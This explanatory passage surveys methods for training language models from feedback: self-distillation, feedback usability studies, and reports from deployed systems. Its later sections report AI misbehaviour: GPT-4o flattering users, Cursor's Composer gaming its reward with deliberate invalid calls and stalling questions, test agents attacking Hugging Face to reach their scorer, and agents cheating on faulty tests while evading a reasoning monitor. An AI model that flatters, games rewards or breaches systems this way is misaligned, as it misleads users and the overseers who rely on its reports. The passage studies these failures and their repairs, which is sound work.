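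As a check, the researchers averaged the token scores over each answer. A correct answer outscored an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. A separate language model given the same material picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the explanations contained useful information that the token probabilities did not capture. Scoring an answer with feedback written about a different answer to the same problem did not solve this.

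The same check gave a very different result for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on biology questions with SDPO, using the correct answer as feedback. Correct answers outscored incorrect ones 81% to 92% of the time, depending on whether the model reasoned at length before answering. Accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose by about 27 points in both set-ups. The two experiments differed in model, subject, feedback and scoring formula, so we cannot tell which of these mattered. The mathematics variants also relied on a contrast between two explanations, which SDPO does not use. But Li and colleagues found that SDPO also collapsed during training on mathematics, and that performance fell to nearly zero for a model without prior instruction training.

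### Repairs proposed between May and October 2026

Li and colleagues argue that the weak point is that the model hasn't been trained to read feedback. Their method alternates between two updates. The first trains the model, with the feedback in view, to give successful answers higher probability than failed ones. The second trains the model to match these improved predictions when it can't see the feedback, as SDPO does.

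*From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tokens that receive undeserved credit. Under the paper's assumptions, a token's signal measures how much the token helps predict the feedback. Generic text can also help predict feedback, and in one coding answer the word "import" and an empty opening phrase received as much credit as the choice of algorithm. The researchers therefore recalculate each token's probability with an unrelated problem in place of the real one, and subtract a tenth of the logarithm of that probability from the signal. Subtracting a much larger fraction made the model worse.

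A third approach is to choose where to apply the signal. In *Learning What to Distill*, Liang, Zhang and Gao (2026) give more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain or where its predictions with and without the feedback disagree. They adjust the cut-off during training.

| Repair | Task and model size | Outcome training | Self-distillation | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to read feedback | Coding, 8 billion | 45.6% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
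| Train the model to read feedback | Science, 8 billion | 73.1% | 74.4% | 77.2% |
| Subtract generic credit | Science and tool use, 8 billion | 58.4% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Subtract generic credit | Science and tool use, 7 billion | 54.6% | 63.8% | 68.2% |
| Weight the tokens | Mathematics, 8 billion | 63.0% | 64.6% | 64.9% |

The repairs improved on plain self-distillation, though some gains were tiny. None of these studies shows a repair fixing a failure as bad as the one in Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics experiment. In mathematics, Li and colleagues' method only delayed the collapse, and they found that outcome training still worked best.

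Liang and colleagues found that self-distillation can improve a model's performance in mathematics. Their model saw a worked solution instead of a critique. The comparison with outcome training was uneven, though, because outcome training used only 200 problems, while the other methods used 16 examples at each of 200 training steps.

### What makes a comment usable

An agent may do better on a second attempt after reading a comment, even without any training, but it might have improved just by trying again. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* with 13 models, each acting as both student and teacher. Students had up to ten attempts at each problem. In one control they retried without comments, and in another they commented on their own work.

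| Task | Retrying | Own comments | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

On the mathematics problems, retrying alone raised accuracy by about 21 points, while retrying with the best teacher's comments raised it by 37. The comments therefore added about 16 points, less than half of the gain they would have appeared to produce without the retry-only control. Even 16 points may be an overestimate, because the researchers picked the best teacher for each student after seeing the results.

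When two teachers worked with the same student, the student did better with the one that solved fewer problems itself in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on the task. A teacher has to diagnose the student's mistake and explain it in a way the student can use, which is a different skill from solving the problem. Showing the teacher the correct answer raised final accuracy on language puzzles from 19.5% to 46.3% in a test with four models, but it helped less on other tasks.

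The student's identity explained 77% to 96% of the variation in improvement, while the teacher's explained 1% to 12%. Cupiał and colleagues conclude that students' ability to act on feedback is a central bottleneck. Their conclusion fits the finding that SDPO works poorly with weak models.

*DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of assessing an agent's actions on 89 computer tasks. One assessor reviewed the whole record after the attempt, including the results of the agent's actions. The other judged each action as it happened, using only the record up to that point, without the action's result. Both assessed individual actions and gave reasons, so the feedback had the same granularity. The agent then started the task again from scratch with the assessments in view. Only this new attempt counted, so extra tries could not inflate the score.

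| Feedback | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 44.6% | 51.4% | 68.5% | 39.3% |
| Whole-record assessment | 44.6% | 62.1% | 73.0% | 47.9% |
| Step-by-step assessment | 42.7% | 65.4% | 73.0% | 46.8% |
| Structured summary | 52.4% | 73.3% | 75.7% | 50.9% |

Neither kind of assessment was consistently better. The researchers' own method did best with all four agents. It groups actions into subtasks, condenses failed attempts and lists what remains to be done. In one task, an agent had found two fragments of a password but never wrote the password to the required file. The method's summary connected the fragments to the missing file, and the agent finished its next attempt in three tool calls. With other kinds of feedback, the agent made 25 to 47 calls and still did not write the file.

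Agents also differed in which feedback they could use. Adding the official test results to the raw record of the first attempt raised GPT-5.5 to 83.9%, but left MiniMax-M2.7 at 44.9%. MiniMax-M2.7 did much better with Liu and colleagues' summary, even though it contained no test results.

### Where the fine detail comes from

In the coding example, SDPO turns the trainer's three-word message into scores for about 100 candidate tokens at every position, but the trainer supplies none of that extra detail. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trainer can give even less feedback. The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own successful revisions. The model then received only a right or wrong mark for each new answer, and its predictions as a reviser supplied all the token-level detail beyond that single bit. Its average score on eight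 mathematics and coding benchmarks rose from 49.8% before training to 57.6% after the revision stage and 60.3% after the token-level stage. GRPO reached 53.1% with the same amount of computation.

Some of the benefit of self-distillation may not come from the feedback's content. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment by Ichihara and colleagues in which the model saw a worked solution, sometimes deliberately corrupted, to a different problem. Self-distillation kept much of its benefit, even though such a solution contains no information about what was wrong with the model's answer.

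The tests with averaged signals and with critiques reduced to "correct" or "incorrect" suggest that written feedback can carry more of the trainer's intent than a mark. Dividing the feedback among tokens adds only the model's interpretation of it. This can speed up learning when the interpretation is right, but can also spread a misunderstanding through the whole answer. For example, a model could take "Don't include n" to mean that the code should not contain a variable called n, and lower the probability of every n it had written.

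A coding test would expose that mistake, but no such test exists for a comment like "this sounds pushy", and most of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers. Song and colleagues included creative writing, where learning from revised answers raised story scores from 6.8 to 8.8 out of 10 compared with training on marks alone, but language models acted as both critic and judge. For preferences like this, a trainer could adapt Nguyen and colleagues' check by personally judging a sample of answers and seeing whether the model's token scores rank them the same way.

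## Evidence from deployed systems

Companies that run chatbots and coding agents have to train for many qualities that no test can check. Their reports show how a model trained on months of feedback behaves when millions of people use it, which laboratory experiments cannot reproduce. The reports seldom show which feedback channel caused a given result, because most products learn from several signals at once and a new version usually changes more than one. Companies also publish only part of their methods and probably only some of their failures.

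### What current products learn from

Comparisons remain a main signal for training conversational models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators compared pairs of replies by how engaging they were, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons supplied the main part of the reward. Meta then gave each new version to a random group of users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased people's use of the characters.

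The annotators' choices were hard to predict. On pairs judged by a single annotator, reward models trained on such choices predicted the annotator's choice about 59–62% of the time, compared with 59% for models without this training. Where three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to 71–73%.

Live tests can sometimes isolate the effect of one change. Meta trained two copies of a model, one on conversations with its latest version and one on conversations with earlier versions. Active users of the first copy used it 10.6% more. This fits Christiano and colleagues' finding that feedback has to cover the situations the learner currently encounters.

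Coding agents learn more from checkable outcomes, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, creates some training tasks for its model Composer by deleting a feature from a working program. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Composer must rebuild the feature, and the program's tests determine the reward. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Composer also earned rewards for brevity and elegance.

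Cursor also trains Composer on what users do with its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours that turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it. In a live comparison, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. People who need working code have a reason to remove bad edits, so it may be harder for a model to get its edits kept just by pleasing users than to get a thumbs-up that way.

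OpenAI also uses written principles. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions behind its reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI does not say who or what grades answers against the Model Spec, or how much weight each signal gets. It does say that the weights shape the resulting behaviour, and it had set them wrongly about a week before publication.

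### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

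The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each of which is a pass/fail score for a whole answer. OpenAI considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but notes that users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A model can learn to flatter because of how its rewards are weighted, even if nobody decided that flattery is good. In a made-up example, a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval counts a fifth as much as the primary reward, the frank answer wins by 0.90 to 0.78. If the two count equally, the flattering answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3.

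Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. But this test, like the new reward, measured approval, so it could not reveal that approval was the wrong target. Other automated tests looked good too, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive user data, and later called this the wrong decision.

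OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behaviour problems could block a release even when user data looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Feedback on long-term satisfaction would be coarser, because it would refer to a person's experience over time instead of one answer.

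Asking for comparisons instead of ratings might not have helped, since side-by-side preferences were among the measures that gave no warning. Finer feedback could have made the flattery worse, because users who enjoy it could have rewarded the flattering sentence directly. The problem was that users were judging whether they liked an answer, while OpenAI wanted to know whether it helped them.

The thumbs ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI initially thought that several changes contributed. But Meta had similar trouble with another approval signal. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Meta's researchers trained a model to earn "Love" reactions. Users gave 28% more Love reactions in live tests, but the model also began to exploit the reward, so the researchers had to balance that reward against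 helpfulness and safety. In the later work on AI characters, Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs-ups only to select examples for the model to imitate, and called using such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

### Agents that pursue the score

A coding agent has more ways to raise its score than a chatbot, because its actions can affect which attempts count. Jackson and colleagues found two examples in Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In one, Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it would probably fail, since those attempts could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those attempts as failures.

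In the second case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is unclear, so a trainer who judged each question separately might have approved many of them. Cursor noticed the problem only because its monitoring showed Composer editing less and less often, and then changed the reward.

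Tests can also reward a correct result that the agent reached in the wrong way. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers often build training tasks from bugs that people have already fixed, and run hidden tests on the agent's final code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on the model of that name, describes agents that obtained the published fix instead of working it out from the bug report. The developers wanted the model to learn how to repair code, but they could not determine from the test results whether it had.

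Agents may pursue a score even when they know their behaviour is unwanted. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the program that scored them, or access to it, and that this was the main motive for about 60%. About 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 expressed a wish to help other agents. AI agents classified the motives, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

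Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, so they had understood at least that part of OpenAI's intent. But an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR concluded that this led agents to look for ways to cheat. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so we cannot tell from the incident whether outcome scores taught it. About 95% of the agents were also instances of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

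*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 controlled, preregistered experiments that tested agents on impossible tasks. Each programming problem included a faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted".

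Marking cheats as rejected did little to prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats and verdicts then cheated. Agents couldn't tell from the word "rejected" what was wrong, and they could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test.

An honest teammate's warning that named the faulty test and the rule worked better. In another experiment, where the cheat carried no label, this warning reduced the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. The two experiments are not directly comparable, but the difference fits the earlier evidence that a written comment can convey more than a mark. But in a third experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record had marked the cheat as accepted.

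Vaid used finished models with fixed parameters, so the agents did not learn from these marks through training. The experiments test how agents interpret feedback on someone else's work. Different models interpreted this feedback differently. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted.

### Repairing the score

These failures may come from badly designed scores rather than from coarse feedback itself. Cursor's two fixes support this view, because they changed what the reward counted and did not require anyone to judge individual steps. However, Cursor published no controlled comparison.

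In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 software tasks with known loopholes, after showing it examples of both honest and cheating solutions. The model always received a single score for a whole attempt. They varied only what happened when they suspected cheating, then tested the model on 120 new tasks.

| Response to suspected cheating | Cheating during training | New tasks genuinely solved within eight attempts |
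|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Withhold the reward if a monitor reading the full output, including the reasoning, objects | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Withhold the reward if checks on the code and how it runs reveal cheating | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Ignore attempts caught by the same checks | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Leave the reward alone but repair the task | 0.06% | 46.7% |

The model could solve 24.2% of the new tasks before this training, so practice with the flawed score taught it nothing useful. Repairing the tasks during training nearly doubled that figure and almost eliminated cheating, even with the same kind of score, so a coarse score does not necessarily lead to cheating. Having the monitor read the reasoning as well as the code did not help, because it soon missed more than 99% of the cheating.

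The result comes from a small model and tasks with known loopholes, and it depends on having a way to distinguish a real solution from a cheat. Developers can often build such a check for code, but nobody has an equivalent test for whether a conversation was good for someone. For conversation, developers can instead limit how hard they optimise an imperfect reward. Meta saw the need for this with the twelfth version of its character model. A reward model based on users' conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but it used far more emojis and engagement among active users was 2.9% lower. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training language models, leaves learned preference rewards until last so that the model has less time to exploit them.

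More detailed feedback can also help developers find what is wrong with a score. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of user behaviour instead of one positive reaction. If a model starts to exploit one of them, its developers can see which one and penalise the model for it.

Even a well-designed score for a whole attempt can be too coarse to correct a small mistake. Cursor gives the example of an agent that tries to use a tool that does not exist, gets an error message, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final result, so the score carries almost no information about it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and used self-distillation on that turn alone. Cursor also kept the score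 for the whole attempt. Its announcement does not compare models trained with and without the hints, so the size of the benefit is unknown.
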